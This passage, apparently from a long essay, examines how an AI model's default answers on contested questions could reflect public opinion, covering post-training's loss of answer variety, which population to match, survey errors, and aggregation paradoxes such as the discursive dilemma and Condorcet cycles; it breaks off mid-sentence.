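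- *The One-Word Census* (2026) covers 105 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it measures how alike their word choices are.
- *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) gave survey questions about motives to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which answered as assigned personas. This tests role-play, not the default.

Newer models are also harder to measure. Liu and colleagues chose commercial models that return token probabilities, which not every company provides. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, so the probability of its first token would reveal little about its answer even if it were available. A researcher would have to ask each question many times and count how often the model gives each answer.

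### What post-training does to the spread

The best evidence that post-training reduces variety comes from comparing a base model with the assistant built from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave such pairs artificial tasks, such as answering A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. They ran each task 200 times and measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target distribution.

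| Model family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

For OLMo-2, a model whose developers have released every stage of training, the error grew at each stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on people's preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Extra training alone does not explain the increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 with extensive extra training on computer code did slightly better than its base model.

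Slocum and colleagues showed that RLHF favours the better-liked response, but that can't be the only reason models' answers lose spread. According to its published description, the Mistral model had no RLHF, and its answers still lost much of their spread.

These tasks are artificial, and the paired models are small. Jang and colleagues had no matched base models for the largest systems. But *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found a similar pattern in 15 pairs of models that picked a whole number from 1 to 30. In one pair, the base model's most likely choice was 17, at 18 per cent, while the post-trained version chose 15 with a probability of 99 per cent. If opinions behave in the same way, post-training can make a different view dominant, rather than just exaggerating the one that was most common in the training text.

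*SimBench* (2025), which compares models with real human responses, found that base models were more accurate on questions where people disagreed, while post-trained models were more accurate where people mostly agreed. So post-training worsens the match mainly on divided questions, where the choice of default matters most.

### Describing opinion and sampling from it

A model that always gives the same answer may still hold good information about how opinion is distributed. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this first with a biased coin. They told a model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its token probabilities were far from the figure in the prompt, but it came much closer when it stated the percentages or wrote out 30 flips in a row.

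They found the same gap on survey questions and on a new dataset about which books people would like to read. The models had to estimate how groups such as Democrats or the people of a given country would answer. GPT-4's average total variation was 0.23 when it stated the percentages, 0.28 when it wrote 30 answers in a row, and 0.55 when measured by its token probabilities. Assuming that every answer is equally popular would have scored 0.36, which is better than GPT-4's token probabilities did.

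Even the stated percentages were not very accurate. Meister and colleagues also had people guess how various US groups would answer, and the guesses were off by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4. But people are poor judges of what their political opponents think, so doing better than them is weak evidence of accuracy.

Later studies find the same gap. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions. The total variation distance from Pew's results was 0.46 when they collected answers from 100 personas per question, and 0.22 when they asked once for the percentages. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models still describe human responses better than they reproduce them, while models trained on human behaviour tend to do the reverse. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) finds that changing the prompt or the sampling settings only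 partly closes the gap.

Raising the temperature fails because, on some of Jang and colleagues' artificial tasks, GPT-4o's probabilities favoured one answer over the next by more than a million to one. Reducing that ratio to 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

Liu and colleagues object to judging models by their estimates of how many people would choose each survey answer, because users see a model's own answers and not its estimates. On 37 per cent of World Values Survey questions, the answer a model rated most popular differed from the one it was most likely to give. An assistant with good estimates can therefore look far more representative on this measure than its users would find it.

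They also found that stated percentages are too evenly spread, with an entropy of 0.85 compared with 0.75 for real people. This can give a model a high score by accident. OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct matched opinion in Mongolia more closely than in all but one of the 66 countries and regions, although it was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia happened to be spread almost evenly across the answers, as were the model's estimates.

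Asking a model for percentages improves the spread of its answers much more than its choice of top answer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the most likely answer was about equally accurate whether they took it from the token probabilities or from the stated percentages. Asking for percentages would therefore help a developer who wants a proportional default more than one who wants a majority default. Meister and colleagues mention that a separate program could draw answers at random from the stated percentages, so the model wouldn't need to do the sampling.

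### Multiple choice and real conversation

People rarely ask an assistant to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Meister and colleagues cite studies in which models expressed different opinions in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones. Santurkar and colleagues call it an open question whether their results carry over to ordinary use.

Refusal rates suggest that models could behave very differently in surveys and in conversation. Developers encouraged models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, yet Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1 or 2 per cent on survey questions. In conversation, the same model might decline to answer or give a balanced summary, and neither response fits on a scale from A to D. A multiple-choice test shows which side a model takes when it has to choose, which may not be what it does by default.

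The mismatch between models' answers and public opinion, and the lack of variety in those answers, are not products of the multiple-choice format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models with survey respondents on OpinionQA questions about gender. The models' answers differed significantly from people's in multiple-choice, rating-scale and open-ended formats. Jang and colleagues also found that answers to a repeated question lacked variety in open-ended tasks. However, neither study shows that a model leans the same way in every format.

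Open-ended answers are harder to score. Jo tried a simple case with questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something people read besides books. Before further training, the small Llama model gave no answer that matched any respondent's on about 30 per cent of the questions. Meister and colleagues kept to multiple choice partly because grading long answers is expensive and can introduce bias. It is also unclear how people normally raise such subjects with an assistant.

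### Wording and the order of answers

A model's answer can depend on how the researcher phrases the question and which option comes first, so a single measurement may reflect the layout of the prompt. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt formats and answer orders, and their overall findings held.

Individual answers are less stable. Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, rephrased the question and moved the persona description to different places in the prompt. This reduced the total variation distance between GPT-4o's answers and Pew's results from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The first three changes also brought the differences between Democratic and Republican personas closer to the real ones, so the extra variety in the answers wasn't just noise.

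Users phrase their questions in many ways, so an assistant's answers probably vary more across the public than when a researcher repeats one prompt. But this variation comes from the wording of the questions and won't necessarily match the spread of public opinion. For example, a leading question could shift the answer for everyone who asks it that way.

Survey respondents are sensitive to wording too, and some give the answer they think is more acceptable. Surveys are still the best available target, but a small gap between a model's answers and the survey results may mean little if a slightly different question would have changed those results by as much.

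### Simulated people and flattened groups

Many of these studies ask a model to play a member of a group, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they simulated a citizens' assembly. This works poorly if the model gives every member of the group the same opinion. When Jang and colleagues asked the same persona the same question 50 times, 57 per cent of the pairs of persona and question produced an identical answer every time. Real people who share a persona's race, sex, age, education, income and party still disagree. Choosing personas to match the Pew respondents didn't reduce the error.

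Models can also exaggerate what sets a group apart. When Meister and colleagues asked models to rate books as Democrats would, only 13 per cent of the simulated readers said they were very unlikely to read a given book, compared with 33 per cent of real Democrats. Showing the models how the group had answered five similar questions greatly reduced the gap, but a developer can do this only where survey data already exist.

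Accurate national totals don't rule out such errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other supporting a proposal. A model that swapped the two groups' figures would correctly report 50 per cent support overall but be wrong by 60 points about each group.

Wu and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They generated several perspectives for each demographic group, where a simpler version of their method generated only one. This reduced the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the simulated answers and those of real respondents from the same group from 0.38 to 0.27. They could make this comparison for about 79 per cent of the simulated groups. The rest, in 17 countries, had no public records of individual answers.

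## Which population should the AI match?

The studies that compared models with the public took their population from a survey, such as American adults or the residents of 66 countries and regions. A company that offers one assistant to the whole world has to decide for itself whose opinions count before anyone can work out what the majority thinks or how opinions are distributed.

Researchers who try to match the spread of opinion mostly choose countries. Wu and Bodhwani sorted this work by population and counted ten uses of countries or regions, five of subgroups such as age groups, and three of an undivided population. Pollsters already survey countries, so the data are easy to get. Although this makes countries a sensible choice for research, it is a poor reason for an assistant to speak for one.

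### Six candidates

Humanity as a whole is a natural choice for a product that people use nearly everywhere. It includes everyone, and nobody could accuse the developer of favouring its own nation. But laws, wages and customs differ greatly between countries, so global opinion on parental leave or the minimum wage might not be sensible for any one country.

A country's people share a government, and many contested questions are about what that government should do. The weakness of matching a country's opinion is that its government's decisions can also affect people elsewhere. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) imagines that the US government plans an atmospheric nuclear test. It can hold the test in Nevada, where the fallout will kill Americans, or near the border, where the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico. Americans vote for the border site in a referendum.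 If only a state's own people should decide what it does, this vote was faultless, though none of the people in danger took part. An assistant that matched American opinion would also recommend the border site, even to Mexicans.

An AI system could match its users, who rely on its answers and whom the company can survey cheaply. But its behaviour also affects other people. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which needs a default driving style for passengers who never choose one. If the car learns from its passengers, it may drive fast, which suits them but pollutes everyone else's air. Baum cites an estimate that programming alone can change such a car's energy efficiency by 13 per cent. Users may also be mischievous. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and they soon taught it to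 be obscene.

Another option is to match everyone an answer affects. This follows what Arrhenius calls the all affected principle, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, which he finds implicit in much democratic thought. In his example, Icelanders should have no say over the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they should have a say over the teachers' hair spray if it destroys the ozone layer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar idea. Since asking everyone is impossible, it suggests drawing a representative sample, electing representatives, or letting people delegate their say to others.

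Critics of the principle object that every decision would need a different electorate. Arrhenius replies that an ideal can help us judge practical procedures without being one itself. The objection is also weaker for an assistant than for a state, because a developer can reweight the same survey for each question instead of holding a new vote. Judging who is affected and by how much is still difficult, and on abortion it is a large part of what people disagree about.

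Paid raters already shape models through RLHF. Unlike survey respondents, they have the advantage of seeing the answers they judge, but nobody chose them to represent anyone. Conitzer and colleagues list the usual ways of recruiting raters, including online marketplaces for paid tasks such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and think recruitment deserves much more discussion.

Experts know more than the public about many factual questions, so an economist's view on whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment deserves more weight than a passer-by's. But economics can't determine how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay, and people who disagree about abortion would also disagree about who the experts on it are. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) propose in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that a system could weight opinions by expertise and fairness as well as by how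 common they are, and show users how it did so. They accept that such weights are policy choices that can't be made from statistics alone.

### One set of opinions, three results

After choosing a population, a developer still has to decide how much weight to give each part of it. Here is an invented example with three countries.

| Country | Population | Support for a view | Share who use the product |
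|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 million | 30% | 10% |
| B | 340 million | 60% | 60% |
| C | 10 million | 80% | 60% |

Overall support $S$ is a weighted average of support in each country:

$$S = w_A \times 30\% + w_B \times 60\% + w_C \times 80\%, \qquad w_A + w_B + w_C = 1.$$

- Counting every person equally gives country A a weight of 0.8, and support comes to 36 per cent.
- Counting every country equally gives each a weight of one third, and support comes to 57 per cent.
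- Counting users gives weights based on 140, 204 and 6 million people. Support comes to 48 per cent, if users think like their compatriots.

Under the majority default, the assistant supports the view if the developer counts countries and opposes it if the developer counts people or users. The average-person default gives the same result on a yes-or-no question like this. Under the proportional default, the assistant would support the view 57 times in 100 if the developer counts countries, 36 if it counts people and 48 if it counts users. Changing the weights would therefore change how often the assistant supports the view, but it couldn't reverse the answer for everybody at once.

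Giving each person equal weight lets country A decide almost everything. Giving each country equal weight protects small nations, but each person in country C then has 140 times the influence of a person in country A, and the result depends on where the borders are. If country A split into two countries and nobody changed their mind, support would fall from 57 per cent to exactly 50. Wu and Bodhwani point out that weighting parts equally always has this weakness, because dividing one part into two increases its influence.

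Counting users makes the result depend on business decisions. If a price rise cut the share of people using the product in country A from 10 to 7 per cent, overall support among users would rise to 51 per cent and the majority default would reverse. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of a later paper by Baum, warns that people could bias an AI by changing who makes up society, for example through fertility policy or genocide. A company could change who its users are without meaning to influence the AI.

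### Why a vote cannot settle the question

Before the public can vote on which population the AI should match, somebody has to decide who votes and how to count the votes. In the invented example, suppose that the people of each country prefer the weighting that gives their country more influence. Weighting by number of people would then win if each person had one vote, because country A has 80 per cent of the people, but it would lose by two to one if each country had one vote.

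In 1983 the political scientist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem. In a passage that Arrhenius quotes, Whelan argues that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so it can't settle who belongs to the group, "the existence of which it presupposes". Baum gives the example of women in the United States and other countries, who first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

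The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if democratic theory doesn't specify who should vote, no choice of voters can violate it (quoted in Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson, *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, 2021). A developer could then poll its own staff and call the result democratic. The all affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects, would rule that out. Taken strictly, though, it would give virtually everyone in the world a say in every country's decisions.

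Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson think part of the problem can be solved. Suppose a departing monarch sets rules for a free and fair vote, and the people then debate an issue and decide it unanimously under those rules. Their decision is surely democratic, even though nobody voted on the rules. So a decision can be democratic without being democratic "all the way down", and a developer could choose a population without an earlier vote and still get a democratic result.

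This removes the regress but doesn't identify the right population. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson, like Arrhenius, look for the answer in what makes democracy valuable. The same approach works for an assistant's default, where the right population depends on why the developer wants to match public opinion. If the aim is to give people a say in what affects them, the developer should count the people affected. If the aim is to restrain the developer, almost any large population will do as long as the developer can't change who is in it, which counts against users and paid raters. If outsiders need to check the result, a country with regular, good surveys is better than humanity as a whole.

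### Children, future people and animals

Baum uses "standing" to mean having one's views included in the process that determines an AI's ethics. He argues that designers can't leave the AI to decide who has standing, because the way they set it up will already favour some answers.

Children are the most familiar case. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and elections exclude them because they are thought to lack the judgement to vote. Leaving them out can change the result. For example, younger people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Baum thinks the exclusion may matter little if parents have standing, because parents care about their children's interests. That argument is weaker where parents and children may disagree, such as on whether parents should be allowed to smack their children.

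Future people could vastly outnumber the living, but nobody can survey them. One option is to rely on living people's concern for them. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ran from minus 6 per cent, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Much of this range seems to come from differences in how researchers measured the rates. The other option is to appoint proxies to say what future people would want. But if each future person counted as much as a living one, the proxies would outvote the living, and the assistant would in effect match the proxies' opinions.

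Animals have interests but can't answer a questionnaire. Researchers can watch their behaviour or scan their brains, but a human still has to interpret the results. Baum considers robots that manage livestock. If the robots learn values only from people, they may continue the cruelty of factory farming or make it worse. If they also learn from the animals, they might treat the animals better, or even conclude that they should set the animals free. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children and animals may need dedicated representatives.

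*Defining the demos* (2012) argues, by contrast, that democratic procedures exist so that people can act together, and that only agents can therefore have a vote, not everyone who has interests. On this view, there have to be limits on what voters may do, to protect the interests of those without a vote.

This view suits defaults based on opinion better than Baum's broader idea of standing does. Animals and future people have no opinions for a survey to record, so including them in the reference population would require someone to guess what they would say. An assistant can take their interests into account more directly by mentioning them. If a user asks about factory farming, for example, it can describe what the animals suffer, whichever population it matches. Older children, however, do have opinions that a pollster could ask for.

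### Who has supplied the data so far

*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) shows how much data a developer could collect from around the world. Visitors to its website decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. The site was available in ten languages, and millions of people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions.

The researchers described overall preferences, but they also found that preferences varied with demographics and that countries fell into three main clusters. The differences between countries correlated with their institutions and deep cultural traits. The researchers hoped the findings would help develop global principles for machine ethics that society would accept. But where the clusters disagree, an average across them may match none of them.

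The sample was also self-selected, since it consisted of internet users who chose to visit the site. It leaves out people who have no internet access or no interest in puzzles about car crashes, no matter how many decisions the site collects. The experiment is good evidence that moral preferences vary between countries, but much weaker evidence of what most people in any one country think.

Data for training assistants usually come from smaller groups. OpenAI's early raters were mostly young graduates, and its 2025 survey left out anyone who couldn't read English. Newer datasets record more about who took part. PRISM, for example, links each participant's profile to their feedback on conversations with AI models, so a developer can see whose preferences it is using and give more weight to groups with too few raters.

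Reweighting can't add people who never took part, and small groups give unreliable estimates. If a survey of 1,000 people divides them by ten regions, five age groups and two sexes, each group has ten members on average. A developer that increased the weight of such a group would be relying heavily on the answers of about ten people.

A dataset with raters from many backgrounds may still record a narrow range of opinion, because raters can't prefer a viewpoint that appears in none of the answers they see. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with another dataset, Community Alignment.

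*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) cites PRISM's finding that people's preferences in conversations with models differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand. So even after a developer has chosen a population, surveys and conversations may give different targets.

### Errors between the sample and the population

Rodemann and colleagues apply a standard list of survey errors to AI training. Three of them matter especially here.

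Coverage errors occur when the list pollsters sample from doesn't match the population they want to study. An online panel leaves out people without internet access, and a list of a product's accounts may include people outside the country being studied.

Non-response distorts survey results when the people who decline to take part differ from those who respond. Suppose a country is evenly divided on a policy, and 60 per cent of supporters answer the survey but only 40 per cent of opponents do. The survey will show 60 per cent support. People may also take part but skip sensitive questions, which are often the contested ones a default has to cover.

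Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with whatever the survey proposes. Suppose 45 per cent of people hold a view, but one respondent in ten agrees with every statement. If the others answer honestly, the survey will report support of

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.45 = 50.5\%.$$

The assistant would then adopt a minority view as if most people held it. If the survey statement had expressed the opposite view, 59.5 per cent would have agreed with it.

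A bigger sample doesn't fix these errors, because it reduces only the random error that comes from asking some people and not others. Statisticians can often correct the other errors, but only by making assumptions. For example, a pollster who gives young respondents extra weight because few young people replied is assuming that those who replied think like those who didn't. When opinion is almost evenly split, even a small uncorrected error can reverse the answer under the majority default.

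### Principles instead of behaviour

Rodemann and colleagues conclude more broadly from these problems that developers should avoid training models on observed human behaviour unless they have to, and should rely where possible on principles stated in advance. Their main reason is that people are better at stating sensible principles than at following them.

Their example is transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ should prefer $x$ to $z$. People generally accept the rule, but many experiments show them breaking it, especially when they have a lot of options. A model trained on their choices would copy these mistakes. Rodemann and colleagues describe an alternative in which a researcher asks about some pairs of options and uses transitivity to infer other preferences instead of asking about them, so the recorded preferences can't contradict one another.

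They also give some experimental evidence that people can prefer text that is less like human writing. Researchers had the language model GPT-2 XL write text using two methods of choosing each word. Text from one method was statistically closer to human writing, while text from the other scored higher on a formula that rewards coherence and variety. Human judges preferred the higher-scoring text, by 66 per cent to 34 for coherence and 59 to 41 for fluency. The model dates from 2019 and the test concerned the quality of prose, so the result offers only an analogy for political opinion.

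Transitivity is unusually easy to agree on, whereas "help the worst off first" is about as contested as the minimum wage. Rodemann and colleagues also defend their rationality principles partly by saying that they meet broad social consensus. That is a claim about what some population thinks, so we still have to decide whose views count.

A milder version may still work, though. In the invented example, a principle that most people supported in each of the three countries would have majority support however the countries were weighted, because an average of figures above 50 per cent is always above 50. People who disagree about the minimum wage may still agree on how an assistant should discuss it. The Americans who helped write a constitution for one of Anthropic's experimental models agreed on many such rules.

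Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge a case for training on observed preferences when a model serves a specific group for a specific purpose. A company that builds a tool for its own staff knows whose preferences matter, unlike the developer of a general-purpose assistant.

### A default that depends on location

A developer could avoid weighing countries against each other by giving each user the default of the country they are in. In the invented example, a majority default would oppose the view in country A and support it in B and C. This is technically possible. Wu and Bodhwani describe a training method, PlurVA-LLM, that adapts a model to Chinese, Indonesian or Sri Lankan settings.

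Choosing the population by a user's location works fairly well for questions about a country's own institutions, such as how to fund its schools. It doesn't help with questions that cross borders, such as where to test a nuclear weapon. Location is also only a rough guide to who someone is. A tourist and a citizen would get the same default, while an emigrant would lose the default of the country where they might still vote. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating country, language and values as interchangeable proxies for culture. They add that a model can reproduce a country's supposed dominant norm and miss substantial disagreement within the country. Using smaller regions would reduce this problem, but any given survey would have fewer respondents in each.

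Ratto and colleagues mention letting users choose which population a system reflects. Like letting users choose an ideological perspective, this doesn't settle what the system should tell people who haven't chosen.

The most serious objection concerns countries where the majority rejects the rights of some residents. Suppose 80 per cent of a country's citizens want to ban a religious minority from worshipping in public. Under a majority default based on location, the assistant would tell everyone there that the ban is right, including members of the minority. Under a proportional default, it would say so four times in five. Surveys used to set the default might leave out minority members who aren't citizens. If a member of the minority crossed into a more tolerant country and asked again, the assistant would defend their right to worship.

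Supporters of local defaults can reply that a foreign company shouldn't overrule a country's people. This argument is strong for parental leave or car-free streets, but much weaker for the ban on worship, because most people who accept majority rule don't think it extends to taking away a minority's basic freedoms. Matching the opinion of all humanity instead would protect the minority only if most of the world were more tolerant than the country's majority.

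Ratto and colleagues say that systems designed to represent many perspectives still need explicit limits based on rights. A developer that added such limits would follow public opinion on some questions and a stated principle on others. It would also have to decide which rights to protect, and it couldn't leave that decision to the majority, because the limits are meant to restrict the majority's power.

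## Can many people's opinions be combined into one coherent view?

A developer that has chosen a population and surveyed it accurately still has to turn thousands of people's answers into something an assistant can say. This can be difficult even for a single question. Suppose 45 per cent of people strongly support a policy, 45 per cent strongly oppose it and 10 per cent are neutral. The median answer is neutral, so an assistant that imitated the average person would express a view that only 10 per cent of people hold.

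One argument for the neutral answer is that it is slightly closer, on average, to people's own answers. If strong opposition is scored as −2, neutrality as 0 and strong support as +2, the neutral answer is 1.8 points away on average, while either strong answer is 2.0 points away. But the median can move suddenly. If just over 5 per cent of the population switched from opposing the policy to supporting it, the median would jump from neutral to strong support.

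Neutral answers are also hard to interpret. A neutral respondent may be undecided, think both sides have a point, or not care, and none of these is a compromise. A country could adopt twelve weeks of parental leave as a compromise, but neutrality on the death penalty doesn't settle whether to have it.

### Average on every question

As the number of questions grows, fewer people are close to average on all of them. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, showed this for body measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He chose ten measurements that matter in clothing design and counted a man as average on one if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. On most measurements, about a quarter of the men qualified.

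Daniels then eliminated men one measurement at a time. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of the 302 had an average sleeve length. Two men were left after nine measurements, and neither was average on the tenth.

If the measurements had been unrelated, only about 82 men would have passed the first three tests. More passed because body measurements tend to be correlated, but nobody passed all ten. Daniels admits that any definition of "approximately average" is arbitrary, and some men would have passed all ten with a wider band.

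In the United States, people's opinions on one issue only weakly predict their opinions on another. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, surveyed Americans about twelve issues and found an average correlation of 0.13 between their answers on different issues. A correlation of 1 would mean that one answer perfectly predicted the other, and 0 that it didn't help predict it. Someone who gives the median answer on taxes may therefore be far from the median on abortion.

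For each issue, Broockman offered seven concrete policies. The middle one was moderate, the two next to it matched the usual Democratic and Republican positions, and the outer four were more extreme than most politicians in either party would support. On a typical issue, about 45 per cent of people chose one of the outer four and only 18 per cent chose the middle one. Yet when Broockman averaged each person's answers across the twelve issues, most people's averages were near the middle. A voter who is far to the left on health care and far to the right on immigration looks moderate on average. People with moderate scores on a standard ideology scale were no more likely than others to support moderate policies.

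Broockman wrote the policies himself with a team of assistants, and he says it is too soon to overturn the usual view of voters based on one set of questions. Other political scientists have since argued that most people with mixed views are centrists. Using a statistical model, they found that a left–right scale summarised the views of about three quarters of voters well. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in *Moderates*, reply that the model almost guaranteed this result. It allowed people who fit the scale to be anywhere along it, but required everyone with genuine views that didn't fit to share a single pattern of opinion. More people will be close to some position on the scale than to one fixed pattern, whatever they think about politics. In a simulation, the model correctly classed voters who were liberal on one group of issues and conservative on another as not fitting the scale, but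 it classed voters with the reverse combination as moderates.

The dispute affects how many people an average-person default would represent. If most people with mixed views are centrists, an assistant that gives the middle answer to every question represents a large group. If Broockman is right, it represents few people, although its answers may look like a fair summary of the whole public. His evidence is more direct, because he offered people moderate policies and recorded how many chose them.

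Following the majority on each issue can also produce a set of views that nobody holds, even if those views don't contradict each other. Broockman imagines five voters and five issues, with a liberal majority on each issue. If each voter is liberal on three issues and conservative on two, an assistant that follows the majority would take the liberal side on all five, making it more liberal than any of the voters.

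### Majorities that contradict one another

Sometimes the majority's views can't all be true, or can't all be carried out. Suppose a country's budget is balanced and a tax cut would reduce revenue. The population consists of three groups of equal size, which answer three questions as follows.

| Group | Lower taxes? | Keep spending the same? | Keep the budget balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No |
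| Second | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Majority opinion can be inconsistent even when each person's views are consistent. For example, a public might split into three equal groups. The first wants lower taxes and the same spending, and accepts a deficit. The second wants lower taxes and a balanced budget, and would cut spending. The third wants the same spending and a balanced budget, and would do without the tax cut. Two thirds of people then support each of the three aims, but no government can provide all three. This is called a discursive dilemma. An assistant that defaulted to the majority view on each question would endorse all three aims.

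The proportional default doesn't avoid the problem if the assistant draws each answer separately. It then says yes to each question with a probability of two thirds, so the chance that it endorses all three aims is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{8}{27},$$

or about 30 per cent. It gives a combination that one of the groups holds only if it says yes exactly twice, which has a probability of

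$$3 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{12}{27}.$$

In the other 15 of the 27 cases, including the 8 contradictory ones, the assistant expresses a set of views that nobody holds. An auditor who checked one question at a time would still find that it matched the public perfectly.

Contradictions like this need at least three linked answers. If more than half of a population accepts one claim and more than half accepts another, at least one person must accept both, so the two claims can't contradict each other unless that person is inconsistent. But three majorities may have no member in common, as in the tax example. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) proves more generally that majority rule is guaranteed to keep the combined answers consistent exactly when the constraints on people's answers can be broken down into constraints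 on no more than two answers each.

Three political claims with such a link are easy to find. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) gives an example that depends only on logic. Two thirds of people think that a country can afford a budget deficit, and two thirds think that if it can, it should spend more on health care. Yet two thirds also think it shouldn't spend more on health care.

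### Why changing the voting rule doesn't help

One might hope that a cleverer rule than majority voting would always produce a consistent view. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that no rule does so while meeting a few modest conditions. They consider a group that must judge at least two separate claims, and also whether both are true. The conditions are:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of people's judgments, as long as each person answers every question and is consistent.
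- **Anonymity.** The rule treats people equally, so the result doesn't depend on who holds which view.
- **Systematicity.** The rule treats claims equally. The group's judgment on a claim depends only on what people think of that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments cover every question, don't contradict one another and include whatever follows from them.

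The tax example shows why these conditions conflict. Take the claims "lower taxes", "keep spending the same" and "don't do both". The first and second groups accept the first claim, the first and third accept the second, and the second and third accept the last. Each claim has two-thirds support, so a rule that treats people and claims equally must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory because the last claim rules out doing the first two together. Rejecting all three is also contradictory, because rejecting "don't do both" means supporting both lower taxes and the same spending.

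A similar argument works for any larger odd number of people, given a suitable spread of views. If the number is even and half the group accepts a claim while half rejects it, the claim and its denial have equal support, so the rule must accept both or neither.

The theorem shows that contradictions are always possible, but not that they are common. A developer might never meet one if people mostly agree. List and Pettit acknowledge that systematicity can also be challenged, because some claims may seem more basic than others. But relaxing it slightly doesn't solve the problem. List reviews later theorems that let the rule differ from one claim to another, as long as the result for each claim depends only on people's judgments of that claim. If the claims are closely enough connected and the rule respects unanimous views, the only rule left is to copy one fixed person's views.

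### Condorcet cycles

A similar problem arises when people rank options. Suppose three voters rank three policies for reducing inequality: a higher minimum wage, job training and a basic income.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum wage | Job training | Basic income |
| 2 | Job training | Basic income | Minimum wage |
| 3 | Basic income | Minimum wage | Job training |

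Among three voters, two may prefer the minimum wage to job training, two may prefer job training to a basic income, and two may prefer a basic income to the minimum wage. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. Whichever policy an assistant recommends, a majority would prefer a different one. If users asked it to compare two policies at a time, an assistant that defaults to the majority view would agree with most voters on each pair, but its answers would not form a consistent ranking of the three.

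Grandi shows that a cycle in majority preferences has the same structure as the discursive dilemma. Each of the three comparisons is a yes-or-no judgment, and transitivity links them, since a consistent person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

Cycles matter for language models because RLHF gives every response a single score, and no set of scores can represent a cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) simulate populations ranking three responses and find that about 6 per cent of the possible mixes of rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that, with at least three raters, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

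These figures come from assumptions about how people rank responses, not from real preference data. The simplest version assumes that every ranking is equally likely, and a more general one allows some responses to be more popular than others, within fixed limits. Real raters probably agree more than this, since almost everyone would put a rude or nonsensical reply last. But an assistant can write an enormous number of different replies to one question, so a result about large numbers of options is more relevant to it than to an election with three candidates.

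A cycle among some of the options doesn't always matter either. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle, but a majority prefers the fourth to each of them. An assistant that follows the majority by default could give the fourth. Under their assumptions, however, such a winner becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three raters, its probability is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so four times as many responses would make a winner about half as likely. Some training methods handle cycles by having the model vary its answers when no response beats all the others.

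### People who contradict themselves

So far every individual has had consistent opinions and given the same answer each time, but real people often don't. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that few Americans' opinions followed a consistent liberal or conservative pattern. He also found that many people changed sides, apparently at random, when interviewers repeated a question two years later, and he concluded that they had no real opinion on it. Other researchers attributed much of the instability to measurement error, meaning that people have opinions but survey questions record them badly.

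Broockman's second round of interviews partly supports both sides. The average correlation between people's two answers on the same issue was 0.56, much higher than the 0.13 between answers on different issues. So people had lasting views on particular issues, but their answers also changed a good deal within weeks.

Random changes affect the three defaults differently. Suppose 70 per cent of people support a policy, but each person has a 10 per cent chance of giving the opposite of their usual answer. The survey will then record

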